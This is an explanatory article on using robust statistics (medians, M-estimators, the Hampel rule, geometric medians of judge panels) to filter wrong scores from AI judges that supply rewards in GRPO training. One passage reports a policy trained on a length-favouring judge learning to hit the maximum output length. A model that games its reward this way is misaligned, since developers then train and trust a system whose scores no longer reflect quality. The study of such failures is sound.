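# Filtering the errors of AI judges with robust statistics

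## How AI judges supply rewards and how their scores go wrong

An AI judge is a language model that scores the output of another language model. Developers use judges to rank models on benchmarks and, increasingly, to train them. In training, the judge's score is the reward, the number that the model learns to increase through reinforcement learning. Some of these scores are wrong, but training treats them as if they were right. Robust statistics, the branch of statistics that deals with data containing bad values, has methods that discard scores far from the others or limit their influence, and methods that monitor a stream of scores and flag changes. How well these methods work depends on how the scores go wrong.

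A program can check the answer to a maths problem or run tests on code, but no program can tell whether a legal memo is well reasoned, so an AI judge scores it instead. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) describe how the information company Thomson Reuters trained a model for legal, tax and journalistic work. About two thirds of the reward functions they list rely on a judge, including those for reasoning, drafting, style and safety. Programs check narrower matters, such as whether a cited case exists.

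### From a response to a score

*ODRPO* (Patel, Wang and Dhillon, 2026) prints the full prompt of a simple judge. A template combines the user's prompt, the response, five requirements (including safety and factuality) and five quality rubrics (such as logic and conciseness). It includes instructions to rate the response from 1 to 10 and to give the lowest score if the response violates any requirement. The judge, a mid-sized open model called Qwen3-30B, then writes its rating as a single entry in JSON, a machine-readable text format. Ordinary code called a parser extracts the number from the first valid JSON in the judge's text.

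If the judge refuses, rambles or omits a bracket, the parser has no number to extract, and the code has to substitute a value. *ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) therefore defines a judge as the model, the rubric and the parser together.

Other judges score several criteria separately. For the drafting and reasoning tasks in *Thomson*, the judge gives each response a score from 1 to 7 on four to six criteria. The code takes the geometric mean of these scores and rescales it to lie between 0 and 1. One low score reduces a geometric mean more than it reduces an ordinary average. For example, scores of 7, 7, 7 and 1 have an ordinary average of 5.5 but a geometric mean of 4.3. Chen and colleagues prefer separate criteria because a judge that gives one overall score has to weigh several qualities at once, and it weighs them differently each time. They also give a score of 0 to any response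 that is not the type of document the user asked for, however well written it is.

### From scores to a training update

In reinforcement learning, the policy is the model in training, and a rollout is one response sampled from it. A score of 7 means little on its own, since 7 may be poor for an easy prompt and excellent for a hard one. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, deals with this by sampling several rollouts for the same prompt and comparing them with one another. The result of the comparison is the advantage. For rollout i with score r_i it is

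A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

where the mean and the standard deviation are those of the group. A positive advantage makes the policy more likely to produce that rollout again, a negative one makes it less likely, and the size of the advantage sets the strength of the push.

Suppose four rollouts score 4, 6, 6 and 8. The mean is 6. The squared differences from the mean are 4, 0, 0 and 4, which average 2, so the standard deviation is the square root of 2, or about 1.41. Dividing each score's difference from the mean by the standard deviation gives advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. Training moves the policy towards the fourth response and away from the first, and the middle two have no effect. If all four had scored 6, every difference from the mean would be zero and the group would provide no training signal.

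Each advantage depends on the whole group, so one wrong score changes the update for every rollout in it. The table below shows the effects of different errors on the same four rollouts, assuming their correct scores are 4, 6, 6 and 8.

| What happens | Scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 4, 6, 6, 8 | 6 | 1.41 | −1.41, 0, 0, +1.41 |
| Each score is off by one point at random | 5, 5, 7, 7 | 6 | 1.00 | −1, −1, +1, +1 |
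| The fourth score fails to parse and becomes 0 | 4, 6, 6, 0 | 4 | 2.45 | 0, +0.82, +0.82, −1.63 |
| The judge adds four points to the first response for its length | 8, 6, 6, 8 | 7 | 1.00 | +1, −1, −1, +1 |
| The judge takes two points off everything | 2, 4, 4, 6 | 4 | 1.41 | −1.41, 0, 0, +1.41 |

The parsing failure does the most dramatic damage. The best response now gets the most negative advantage, and the worst one, which should have been discouraged, gets an advantage of zero. The uniformly harsh judge in the last row does no damage, because subtracting the mean cancels any error that all rollouts share.

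Judges differ widely in harshness. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 judges scored 977 Portuguese exam essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The harshest and most lenient judges differed by 219 points on average, although all 12 correlated about equally well with human scores. This gap would be a serious problem for a school that used these judges to decide who passes, but not for GRPO, as long as the same judge scored the whole group with equal harshness. The errors that matter for GRPO are those that differ between responses to the same prompt.

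### Random, gross and systematic error

Random error is scatter in the scores a judge gives when it rates the same response more than once. Some scatter is normal because language models sample their words, but it can be large. Patel and colleagues found that their judge could give the same response a 2 one time and a 10 another.

Gross errors are occasional scores that have nothing to do with the response. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an example in a system that automatically rewrote a judge's prompt to improve it. One rewrite replaced the entire scoring rubric with a placeholder. The judge then produced text that the parser could not read, and the parser silently entered a 3 for everything. These constant 3s were closer to the human scores than the original judge's 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system selected the broken prompt. Only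 a human audit caught the mistake.

More often the substitute is zero. *SLCA-GRPO* (2026) and *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) both assign zero when the judge's output does not parse. Both present this as the conservative choice, and it does prevent a garbled output from earning a high reward. But zero is neutral under GRPO only if the group's mean reward is also zero. Otherwise it counts for or against the response, usually heavily against it.

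A systematic error is a wrong score that a judge repeatedly gives to a recognisable kind of response. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) compared seven language models in two modes, one of which let them think continuously during a conversation. The judge preferred the continuous mode for all seven, by up to 8.4%, while a second judge from a different model family preferred the other mode for all seven. The disagreement alone did not show which judge was wrong, but a further test did. When the first judge scored the same transcripts without the models' private reasoning, seeing only what a user would hear, most of the advantage vanished for six of the seven. The judge had been rewarding visible reasoning and a familiar style.

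A policy can pick up a judge's preference in training. *QUBRIC* (2026) compared several judges as the source of reward. One judge, based on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, favoured longer responses, and the policy trained on its scores reached the maximum output length more often.

Averaging a judge's repeated scores can remove only random error. If a judge scores a response K times with independent random errors, the standard deviation of the average falls by a factor of the square root of K, so 16 scorings cut it to a quarter. A bonus for length is in every score, so averaging leaves it unchanged. Averaging dilutes gross errors but does not remove them. If a response deserves an 8 and 3% of its scores come out as 0, the average approaches 7.76 as more scores are added. If something in the response causes a parsing error, every repetition may fail in the same way.

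An AI judge's scores can be stable and still inaccurate. In Sunkavalli's study of essay scoring, one or two scorings per essay were enough to make a judge's scores highly reproducible. But on three of the four English essay sets, repeated scoring did not make the judges as accurate as a second trained human rater. Sunkavalli attributes this to bias, which repeated scoring does not remove.

### How large the random error is

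Patel and colleagues made the most direct measurement for training. They drew 1,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a large public collection, and had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, write eight responses to each. Their judge then scored every response 16 times from 1 to 10. The result was 1,000 tables, each with eight rows and 16 columns. A perfectly consistent judge would rank the eight responses in the same order in every column.

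Kendall's W measures how close the columns come to that. Each scoring ranks the responses, and W adds up the ranks that each response receives. If the scorings agree, one response collects all the top ranks and another all the bottom ones, so the totals lie far apart. If the scorings are unrelated, good and bad ranks even out and the totals are nearly equal. With m rankings of n items, and S for the sum of the squared distances of the totals from their mean,

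W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

which is 1 for perfect agreement and close to 0 for none, provided that m is reasonably large.

The median W was 0.614, with a long tail of prompts well below that. Ignoring ties, two scorings of the same eight responses typically had a rank correlation of about 0.59. GRPO normally scores each rollout once, so the policy learns from only one of the 16 orderings. Patel and colleagues conjecture that stable training needs a W of at least 0.9, but they did not test this.

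In the worst cases, the standard deviation of a response's 16 scores reached about 4.5. This is close to the maximum possible on a scale from 1 to 10 and requires an almost even split between 1s and 10s. The rule that a single violation brings the lowest score may well contribute, since uncertainty about whether a claim is false would then make the judge's scores jump between the two ends of the scale.

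W also falls when the responses are about equally good, so a low W does not necessarily mean the judge is unreliable. All eight responses came from the same model, and the average scores in the experiment varied much more between prompts than between responses. This probably explains why Sunkavalli's judges look so much steadier, since essays by hundreds of students differ far more than eight attempts by one model. The lower figure is the relevant one for GRPO, which always compares attempts by one model.

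Other measurements vary widely:

- In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a judge answered yes-or-no questions about ten fixed solutions, ten times each, and its answers agreed at a rate of 0.983.
- In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026), a judge scored eight successive versions of 39 tables three times. All three scores were identical in 68.6% of cases, yet the mean W was only 0.362. Three random rankings would average 0.333, so the judge could hardly put the versions in a consistent order, although ties may also have lowered the figure.
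- Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two older and smaller OpenAI models 50 times which of two good responses was better. On average 13.6% of the verdicts went against the majority, and it took 11 votes to recover the 50-vote verdict with 95% probability. Setting the temperature to zero, which should make a model's output repeatable, reduced the inconsistency but did not end it.

Narrow questions with clear answers seem to produce much less scatter than an overall mark, at least when the responses are close in quality.

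The variance of the scores in a group is the sum of two parts, the real differences between the responses and the judge's own scatter, and one score per response gives only the total. According to *RAR²* (2026), a wide spread of yes-or-no verdicts between rollouts is therefore no evidence that a second scoring would produce the same spread. To separate the two parts, Chen and colleagues test their judges before training by scoring a fixed set of responses several times. They reject judges whose apparent distinctions are mostly scatter. They found the ratio of the two parts a useful, if imperfect, predictor of whether a reward would rise in training.

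Scoring each rollout several times throughout training is expensive, since a call to the judge often costs more than the rollout it scores. It may also improve the policy very little. Patel and colleagues trained a policy with a method related to GRPO and used the most common of several scores as the reward. Using 16 scores per rollout instead of one raised the policy's win rate against its untrained version from 53.2% to 54.6%, and with 32 scores the win rate fell slightly. Their own method, which changes how the advantage is calculated, did better with a single score.

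### How often scores fail to parse

Gross errors are rarer, and fewer people have counted them. While looking for a safer way to combine several judges, Acharya and colleagues collected about 28,000 scorings and recorded each parsing failure. Their main pool contained 13 open-weight judges with 4 billion to 675 billion parameters. On average, 0.59% of scores failed to parse on HelpSteer 2, a benchmark with 1,000 items, compared with 3.38% on 100 multilingual items from HelpSteer 3 and practically zero on UltraFeedback. The multilingual figure is rough because it rests on only 44 failures in 1,300 scorings.

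The paper also attributes a 33% failure rate on the multilingual items to the smallest judge, Gemma-4B, but its chart of 13 judges, which includes Gemma-4B, shows none failing on more than 16% of those items. The 33% appears as the maximum in a wider pool of 16, which adds three Claude models, and the averages for the two pools imply that one of those three produced it. If so, larger models can fail often too.

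Even at the low rates, failures affect a larger share of groups than of individual scores. If failures are independent, a rate of 0.59% affects about one in 21 groups of eight rollouts, and a rate of 3.38% affects nearly one in four. Parsing failures are avoidable, though. Sunkavalli asked for compact JSON and recorded no parsing failures in more than 110,000 calls to 12 judges.

The fallback value of zero is also not always easy to spot. HelpSteer 2 scores run from 0 to 4, so a zero is the worst possible score. The multilingual items use a scale from −4 to 4 for preferences between two responses, so a zero looks like a tie.

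### What a filter has to work with

Code that detects a parsing failure can drop the score and ask the judge again. If it substitutes a fallback value instead, the score carries no record of the failure. Suppose four rollouts score 7, 8, 7 and 1. The 1 may be a parser's fallback, an unlucky draw from an erratic judge, or the score of a judge that always marks down a certain style. It may also be correct, because the response invented a fact and the judge's instructions assign the lowest score for that. Each case calls for different treatment, but a filter receives the same four scores in all of them and has to infer from their pattern which are wrong.

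## What counts as an outlier, and how much error an estimate can bear

An outlier is a value that looks inconsistent with the rest of the data, whether or not it is wrong. *How to Detect and Handle Outliers* (Iglewicz and Hoaglin, 1993) illustrates the difference between outliers and errors with 20 invented measurements, four of which come from a wrongly set instrument. One of the four, 17.64, is far from everything else. The other three lie between 7.36 and 7.92, as do the 16 correct values, so they don't stand out.

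Outliers and errors don't always coincide in judge scores. A parser that records the middle of the scale when it can't read a judge's output produces gross errors that look ordinary, while a 1 among several 8s is an outlier even if the 1 is deserved. Filtering scores by their pattern therefore requires an assumption that links unusual scores to wrong ones.

### The contamination model

The statistician Peter Huber proposed the standard assumption in 1964. In his contamination model, every value comes from the mixture

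F = (1 − ε)P + εQ

where P is the distribution of normal scores, Q is the distribution of gross errors and ε is the contamination rate. With probability 1 − ε the judge scores as usual, and with probability ε something else produces the number. Q can be any distribution at all, and nothing in the data marks which scores came from it.

Acharya and colleagues apply this model to panels of judges under three assumptions. The judges' normal behaviour must be unbiased, meaning that scores from P average out to the correct score. The judges must also err independently, which the paper calls unrealistic for models trained on overlapping text. Finally, the average contamination rate must be below one half, because a majority of bad scores can imitate any distribution, and no calculation can then recover the correct score.

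Parsing failures fit the model well, with Q as a single spike at the fallback value. A bonus that a judge always gives for length does not fit, because it is part of the judge's normal behaviour and so belongs to P. A filter built on the model will therefore treat the inflated scores as good.

The model also assumes that all the values estimate the same quantity, as eight scorings of one response do. The scores of eight rollouts violate this assumption because each rollout has its own correct score, and an excellent rollout's score may be as far from the rest as a gross error. The examples below therefore use repeated scorings of one response unless otherwise stated.

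### Breakdown point

Suppose a judge scores a response eight times and the results are 7, 7, 8, 6, 7, 8, 7 and 0, where the 0 comes from a parsing failure. The mean is 6.25 and the median is 7. If the last score had been 7, the mean would have been 7.13 and the median still 7.

The breakdown point is the smallest fraction of bad values that can move an estimate arbitrarily far. One bad value is enough for the mean, so its breakdown point is 1/8 here and approaches zero in large samples. The median of eight scores is the average of the fourth and fifth in order. Three bad scores cannot push it outside the range of the good ones, but four can, so its breakdown point is 4/8. No estimator that moves up and down with the data can do better than about one half. (Some textbooks give the largest fraction an estimate can tolerate instead, which is 3/8 for this median and 0 for the mean.)

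The number of bad scores in a set varies by chance. If errors are independent, a set of eight scores contains four or more bad ones about 0.5% of the time when the contamination rate ε is 0.1, and 19% of the time when ε is 0.3. So a contamination rate well below one half can still break the median of a small set.

No score on a judge's scale can be arbitrarily wrong. Acharya and colleagues prove that the mean of a panel has unbounded bias at any positive contamination rate ε, but their proof moves the bad score farther and farther away, which is possible only if the parser accepts numbers outside the scale. If the parser checks the range, the bias of the mean is at most ε times the length of the scale, or 0.9 points for ε = 0.1 on a scale from 1 to 10. This is still a large error when the responses differ by a point or two. For bounded scores, the breakdown point alone is therefore a poor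 guide to how much error a bad score causes.

### Influence

The influence function measures the effect of a small amount of contamination at a particular value x. For an estimate T and a distribution of scores F, it is

IF(x) = lim (t → 0) [T((1 − t)F + tΔ_x) − T(F)] / t

where Δ_x is a spike at x. In words, replace a tiny fraction t of the scores with x, see how far the estimate moves, and divide by t. For the mean, the result is x minus the mean, which grows without limit as x moves away. For the median m it is +1/(2f(m)) or −1/(2f(m)), where f(m) is the density of scores at the median. Only the side on which x falls matters, so a 0 has no more influence than a 5.

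Many other estimators belong to a family called M-estimators. An M-estimate μ solves

Σ ψ((x_i − μ)/s) = 0

where s is a measure of spread and the function ψ sets how hard each score pulls on the estimate. If ψ(u) = u, the solution is the mean. If ψ(u) is just the sign of u, it is the median. Huber's estimator uses ψ(u) = u up to a cut-off and a constant beyond it, so distant scores keep a limited pull. This is bounding. In a redescending estimator, the pull rises at first and then falls back to zero, which amounts to gradual rejection. A popular choice, as Rousseeuw and Hubert (2017) note in *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics*, is Tukey's bisquare function, ψ(u) = u(1 − (u/c)²)² for u between −c and c, and zero outside.

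A trimmed mean drops a fixed number of scores at each end and averages the rest. A distant score still has some influence even when it is dropped, because it changes which other scores are kept. If the lowest score is a 0, for example, trimming removes the 0 and keeps a 6 that it would otherwise have removed.

The table shows the result of each estimator on the eight scores, for three different values of the last score. The cut-offs are in points to keep the arithmetic simple.

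| Estimator | Last score 7 | Last score 5 | Last score 0 | Breakdown point | Influence of a very distant score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7.13 | 6.88 | 6.25 | 1/8 | Unlimited |
| Median | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 | 4/8 | Constant |
| Trimmed mean (one score dropped at each end) | 7.17 | 7.00 | 7.00 | 2/8 | Constant |
| Huber (constant pull beyond 1.5 points) | 7.13 | 6.93 | 6.93 | 4/8 | Constant |
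| Bisquare (no pull beyond 4 points, starting from the median) | 7.13 | 6.96 | 7.15 | 4/8 | Zero |

With the bisquare estimator, a last score of 5 lowers the estimate more than a last score of 0, because the 0 gets no weight. This is sensible if very low scores are nearly always parsing failures, but dangerous if the judge gives them to the worst responses.

Each alternative to the mean has a drawback. Acharya and colleagues point out that choosing how much to trim requires knowing the contamination rate. Trimming too little leaves bad scores in, and trimming too much discards good ones. Huber's cut-off also depends on ε. For normal data with ε = 0.1, a cut-off of about 1.14 standard deviations minimises the largest possible variance. This result assumes that the bad values lie symmetrically around the centre, which *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (2025) describes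 as a common requirement, but fallback zeros all lie on one side.

The median needs no tuning but is less precise. For normal data its variance is about 1.57 times that of the mean in large samples, so the median of eight clean scorings is worth roughly the mean of five. (For judges that score several criteria at once, the geometric median extends the idea to whole sets of scores.)

### Robust does not mean unbiased

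A high breakdown point guarantees only that an estimate will not go arbitrarily wrong. Suppose that normal scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on the correct score, and that all the bad scores are too high. The median b of the mixture must have half of all scores below it. Since none of the bad scores are there, that half consists entirely of good ones:

(1 − ε)Φ(b) = 1/2

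Here Φ(b) is the fraction of a standard normal distribution that lies below b. Solving for b gives the largest possible bias of the median:

b = Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − ε)))

This is about 0.14 standard deviations at ε = 0.1, 0.32 at ε = 0.2 and 0.57 at ε = 0.3. It grows without bound as ε approaches one half.

No other estimator has a smaller worst-case bias. The lecture notes *Short course on robust statistics* (2025) prove this using two bell curves, each multiplied by 1 − ε, with centres 2b apart. Taking the higher curve at each point gives an outline with an area of exactly 1, so it is a possible distribution of scores. It could come from a correct score at the left centre with bad scores added on the right, or from a correct score at the right centre with bad scores added on the left. An estimator gets the same data in both cases, so it must be off by at least b in one of them.

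According to *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* (2024), the squared error of the median is σ²(1/n + ε²), up to constant factors, when ε is below one fifth. σ is the standard deviation of the normal scores and n is their number. Collecting more scores shrinks the 1/n term but not the ε² term.

The influence function underestimates the bias when contamination is heavy, because it describes only the effect of vanishingly small amounts of contamination. Multiplying the median's influence by the contamination rate ε gives a predicted bias of 0.125 standard deviations at ε = 0.1, close to the true 0.14. At ε = 0.3, the predicted bias is 0.38, but the true bias is 0.57. By a rule of thumb in the lecture notes, these predictions are accurate up to a quarter of the breakdown point and usable up to half of it, which for the median means contamination rates of 12.5%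 and 25%.

Ordinary parsing failures add negligible bias to the median, less than 0.01 standard deviations at the 0.59% failure rate that Acharya and colleagues measured on HelpSteer 2. But the formula measures bias from the centre of P, which may itself be wrong. If the judge normally gives one point too many for a confident tone, the median will also be one point too high.

### The Hampel rule

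A rejection rule decides which scores are bad, whereas the estimators above reduce the effect of bad scores without identifying them. The classical rule flags any value more than three standard deviations from the mean, and it fails on small sets because a bad value increases the standard deviation used to judge it. Iglewicz and Hoaglin cite a proof that no value among n can be more than (n − 1)/√n standard deviations from the mean. For n = 8 the limit is 2.47, or 2.65 if the code divides by n instead of n − 1 in the standard deviation, so the rule can never flag anything. GRPO advantages calculated with either divisor in a group of eight therefore cannot exceed 2.65, and a filter that discards advantages beyond 3 would do nothing.

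The Hampel rule, named after the statistician Frank Hampel, replaces the mean with the median and the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation, or MAD. The MAD is the median distance of the values from their median. In normal data, half of the values lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the centre, so multiplying the MAD by 1/0.6745, or 1.4826, makes it comparable to a standard deviation. The rule rejects x_i if

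|x_i − median| > 3 × 1.4826 × MAD

For the scores 7, 7, 8, 6, 7, 8, 7 and 0, the calculation is:

1. The median is 7.
2. The distances from it are 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0 and 7.
3. In order, they are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 and 7, so the MAD is 0.5.
4. The scaled MAD is 0.74, and three times that is 2.22.
5. The rule keeps scores between 4.78 and 9.22 and rejects the 0.

The mean of the remaining seven scores is 7.14.

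The cut-off of three is a convention. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) uses it, but Rousseeuw and Hubert use 2.5, and Iglewicz and Hoaglin recommend 3.5. The 0 is an outlier under all three cut-offs because it is 9.4 scaled MADs from the median. A 5 in its place would be 2.7 scaled MADs away and would be an outlier only under the 2.5 cut-off.

Even clean data sometimes trigger the rule. When Iglewicz and Hoaglin simulated error-free samples of ten normal values, a cut-off of 3.41 produced a false alarm 10% of the time. They suggest using such rules to pick out values to investigate, and warn against discarding data without great care. No one has time to investigate each flag in a training run that scores thousands of rollouts per step.

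### Masking and swamping

Masking occurs when several bad values keep one another from being detected. Iglewicz and Hoaglin show it with eight numbers between 2.1 and 2.6 followed by 8.2 and 8.3. A standard test for a single outlier finds none, because the two large values together inflate the standard deviation. If the 8.3 is removed, the same test flags the 8.2. Using the median and the MAD avoids the problem here, because both values lie more than 25 scaled MADs from the median.

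The Hampel rule can still miss bad scores on a judge's scale. If a second parsing failure turns one of the 7s in the example into a 0, the MAD doubles to 1 and the rule still rejects both zeros. With a third failure, the scores are 7, 7, 8, 6, 8, 0, 0 and 0. The median is now 6.5 and the MAD is 1.5, so the rule allows distances of up to 6.67 and keeps all three zeros, which are 6.5 away. This happens even though only three of the eight scores are bad, which is below the breakdown point. The rule would catch the bad scores if they were farther away, but a fallback of zero is never more than a few points from the good scores.

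Swamping is the opposite problem, in which bad values make good ones look like outliers. Iglewicz and Hoaglin's example is a set of 11 strength measurements of gear teeth. The lowest, 1958, is a clear outlier, but the next lowest, 2185, is not. A test that treats these two values as a block flags both as outliers, because the 1958 makes the block look extreme. In judge scores, swamping is most severe when failures become the majority. If five of eight scorings fail to parse and become 0, the median is 0 and the Hampel rule rejects the three genuine scores.

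### Coarse scales and a MAD of zero

Judges usually give whole numbers on a short scale, so many scores are equal. When more than half of them are equal, the MAD is zero and the Hampel rule treats every other score as an outlier. In the running example, this would happen if the last score were a 7 instead of a 0. Five of the eight scores would then be 7s, and the rule would reject the 6 and both 8s, although nothing is wrong with them.

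This happens most often with the most consistent judges. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 judges score responses to 5,000 prompts ten times each. For the most consistent judges, 70 to 80% of scores matched the most common score for that response, compared with 40 to 50% for the least consistent. If each score matches the most common one with 75% probability, independently of the others, then 89% of sets of eight scorings have a MAD of zero. At 45%, the most common score fills more than half of the set only 26% of the time. With a consistent judge, the Hampel rule therefore often rejects every score that differs from the most common one, whether by one point or seven. When the scores belong to different rollouts, the rule can remove a rare success in the same way.

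Other robust measures of spread can fail in the same way. Rousseeuw and Hubert describe Q_n, which uses the distances between pairs of values. It is also zero for a set of eight scores in which five are equal. A simple remedy is to set a minimum for the scaled MAD. With a minimum of one point, the rule rejects only scores more than three points from the median. The developer then has to decide how much scatter is normal, and can estimate this from repeated test scorings like those Chen and colleagues run before training.

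A finer scale also reduces ties. In Girrbach and colleagues' comparison of preferred and rejected responses, the judge Llama 3 70B gave both the same score in about 43% of pairs on a scale from 1 to 5, but in 27% on a scale from 1 to 10. They also tested averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each, so that the result can be any value on the scale. But a new scale can change the judge's behaviour. *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that the width, step size and starting point of the scale systematically affected scores, with some of the largest effects on narrow and shifted ranges. A developer who changes the scale should therefore measure the judge's normal scatter again.

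### Three hard cases

The judge that Patel and colleagues tested split its scores almost evenly between 1 and 10 for some responses. In a simplified set of four 1s and four 10s, the median is 5.5, the MAD is 4.5 and the Hampel rule rejects nothing. If one of the 10s becomes a 1, the median falls to 1, the MAD falls to zero and the rule rejects the remaining three 10s. If one of the 1s becomes a 10 instead, the rule rejects the remaining three 1s.

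That single score moves the median by 4.5 points but the mean by only 1.1, because the median's influence, 1/(2f(m)), is large when few scores lie near the median. With two clusters, the median is less stable than the mean and arguably less informative. If the clusters are two verdicts on whether the response violates a requirement, a mean of 5.5 shows the judge's indecision, whereas a median of 1 after a five-to-three split hides it.

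The same judge also produced sets with a single stray score. Patel and colleagues report excess kurtosis of around 10 for these sets. Excess kurtosis measures how much rare, distant values contribute to the spread, and its maximum for 16 scores is about 11, when 15 agree and one differs. A rule suited to these sets can go badly wrong on the evenly split ones.

Scores can also cluster across different texts. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025), Llama-3.3-70B gave most texts in one dataset either a 1 or an 8. If such a judge gave five responses in a group an 8 and the other three a 1, the Hampel rule would reject all three 1s, even if those responses were bad.

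Many judges give mostly high scores, which makes the set of scores skewed. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), two Qwen models that scored solutions to research-level maths problems put most of their scores near 10, while two GPT-OSS models used much more of the scale. Suppose a judge like the Qwen models gives 10, 10, 9, 10, 9, 10, 9 and 6. The median is 9.5 and the MAD is 0.5, so the Hampel rule keeps scores between 7.28 and 11.72. It rejects the 6, which raises the mean from 9.13 to 9.57.

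The upper limit is above the top of the scale, so the rule can remove scores that are too harsh but never ones that are too generous. If this judge's normal scores have a long lower tail, the 6 belongs to that tail and removing it is a false rejection. Rousseeuw and Hubert describe the same problem with the boxplot, another common outlier rule, which assumes symmetry and flags many regular values in skewed data. They recommend a version that adjusts its limits for skewness. Such an adjustment could keep the 6, but it could not identify an undeserved 10.

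The Hampel rule can reject a dissenting judge who is right. Eight different judges score a legal memo 7, 8, 7, 7, 8, 7, 8 and 1. Seven of them found it well argued, but the eighth noticed that its main precedent does not exist. The median is 7 and the MAD is 0.5, so the rule rejects the 1, just as it rejected the parsing failure.

Under the contamination model, seven of the eight scores are bad, so the requirement that most scores be good is not met. Using a different robust estimator would not help. According to *Propagation of outliers in multivariate data* (2009), most robust procedures identify the values that come from the minority component of the mixture and reduce their influence, which here would mean reducing the influence of the one good score.

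Distinguishing this case from a parsing failure takes evidence beyond the scores. If the developer runs the eighth judge again, a parsing failure will often be replaced by an ordinary score, while a judge that found an invented precedent is likely to give another 1. If the developer keeps the judge's written explanation, it names the precedent, and the developer can search a legal database to check whether that precedent exists.

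## Combining the scores of several judges

A developer who wants a second score can ask the same judge again or ask a different judge. Both cost one more call, but they remove different errors. Suppose that each score is the sum of four parts:

score = correct score + b + c + e

Here b is an error that every judge makes on this response, c is an error that one particular judge makes every time it scores this response, and e is random error. Let N judges score the response K times each. If their c and e errors are independent and average out to zero, the mean of all the scores has an expected squared error of

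b² + τ²/N + σ²/(NK)

where τ² is the variance of c and σ² is the variance of e. Asking one judge again raises K, which shrinks only the last term. Adding judges shrinks the last two. With six calls, one judge asked six times leaves an error of b² + τ² + σ²/6, while six judges asked once leave b² + τ²/6 + σ²/6. Different judges are therefore the better purchase, as long as the extra ones are about as good as the first. The shared error b remains either way.

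### Asking one judge again

Repeated scoring is still worth paying for on a sample of responses, because it shows how much of the spread in a judge's scores is real. Suppose a judge scores four responses four times each:

| Response | Scores | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7, 8, 7, 6 | 7 | 0.67 |
| B | 5, 7, 6, 6 | 6 | 0.67 |
| C | 6, 6, 5, 7 | 6 | 0.67 |
| D | 5, 4, 6, 5 | 5 | 0.67 |

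The calculation has three steps (all variances divide by n − 1):

1. The variance within each row is 0.67. The response is the same throughout a row, so this is the judge's random error.
2. The variance of the four means is also 0.67. It contains real differences between the responses and some leftover random error.
3. A mean of four scores has a quarter of the random variance of one score, or 0.17. Subtracting this from 0.67 leaves 0.50 for the stable differences.

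A single score therefore has a variance of 0.50 + 0.67 = 1.17, of which 43% comes from stable differences between the responses. This share is called reliability. Averaging four scores divides the 0.67 by four, so the total variance falls to 0.50 + 0.17 = 0.67 and the reliability rises to 75%. Chen and colleagues use the same kind of subtraction when they screen judges before training.

*RAR²* applies the idea to yes-or-no criteria. If q is the probability that the judge passes a given response, the variance of the verdicts is

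Var(q) + E[q(1 − q)]

where the first term is the stable difference between responses and the second is the judge's indecision. Suppose a judge passes two responses 90% of the time and two others 10% of the time. The terms are 0.16 and 0.09. For another criterion, the judge tosses a coin on all four responses, and the terms are 0 and 0.25. The total is 0.25 in both cases, although the second criterion is worthless.

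In the small groups used in training, the subtraction is unstable and can give a negative variance. *RAR²* therefore estimates the probability that a criterion's reliability is at least one half, and drops the criterion if that probability is too low. This removes criteria on which the judge is erratic, but keeps a criterion on which the judge reliably favours long responses, because the error c is as stable as a real difference in quality.

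Repeated scoring during training gave Patel and colleagues a small benefit, which grew somewhat when they also used their own method of calculating the advantage. The win rate of one variant rose from 57.2% with one score to 59.8% with 32.

### What a different judge adds

Judges from different developers often lean in different directions. Acharya and colleagues compared 16 judges with the labels in UltraFeedback, which run from 1 to 5. Three Claude models scored between 0.26 and 0.83 points too low on average, depending on the model and the attribute, and the small model Gemma-4B scored between 0.50 and 0.73 points too high. A panel that contains both kinds is closer to the labels than either. (The labels came from GPT-4, an older AI judge, so "too low" here means lower than GPT-4.)

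A judge's constant bias cancels out in GRPO only if every judge scores every rollout in the group. Suppose three judges are off by +0.5, 0 and −0.8 points, so their average is off by −0.1. If the third judge's output fails to parse for one rollout and the code averages the other two scores, that rollout's average is off by +0.25. It gains 0.35 points relative to the rest of the group because the harsh judge did not score it. The code can avoid this by asking the judge again or by subtracting each judge's usual bias from its scores before averaging.

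### The geometric median of a panel

The simplest way to combine a panel is to average it. Verga and colleagues proposed this in 2024 under the name PoLL, for Panel of LLM Evaluators, using several smaller models in place of one large judge. RoPoLL, the method of Acharya and colleagues, keeps the panel and changes the calculation:

1. N judges, each built on a different language model, receive the same rubric and score the same response.
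2. A shared parser turns each output into a list of d scores, one per attribute, such as helpfulness and correctness. The list is a point in d-dimensional space.
3. The code finds the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the judges' points.

In symbols, with y_i for the scores of judge i and ‖·‖ for ordinary straight-line distance, the geometric median is the z that minimises

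Σ ‖z − y_i‖

With a single attribute, the geometric median is the ordinary median, so the combined score of three judges is the middle one. The geometric median is unrelated to the geometric mean, which Chen and colleagues use to combine one judge's criteria.

With two or more attributes there is no general formula, so RoPoLL uses the Weiszfeld iteration. It starts from the mean of the panel's scores and weights each judge by 1 divided by the distance between its scores and the current estimate, with a tiny minimum distance to prevent division by zero. The weighted average becomes the new estimate, and the procedure repeats until the estimate stops changing. This takes microseconds, compared with seconds for a call to a judge.

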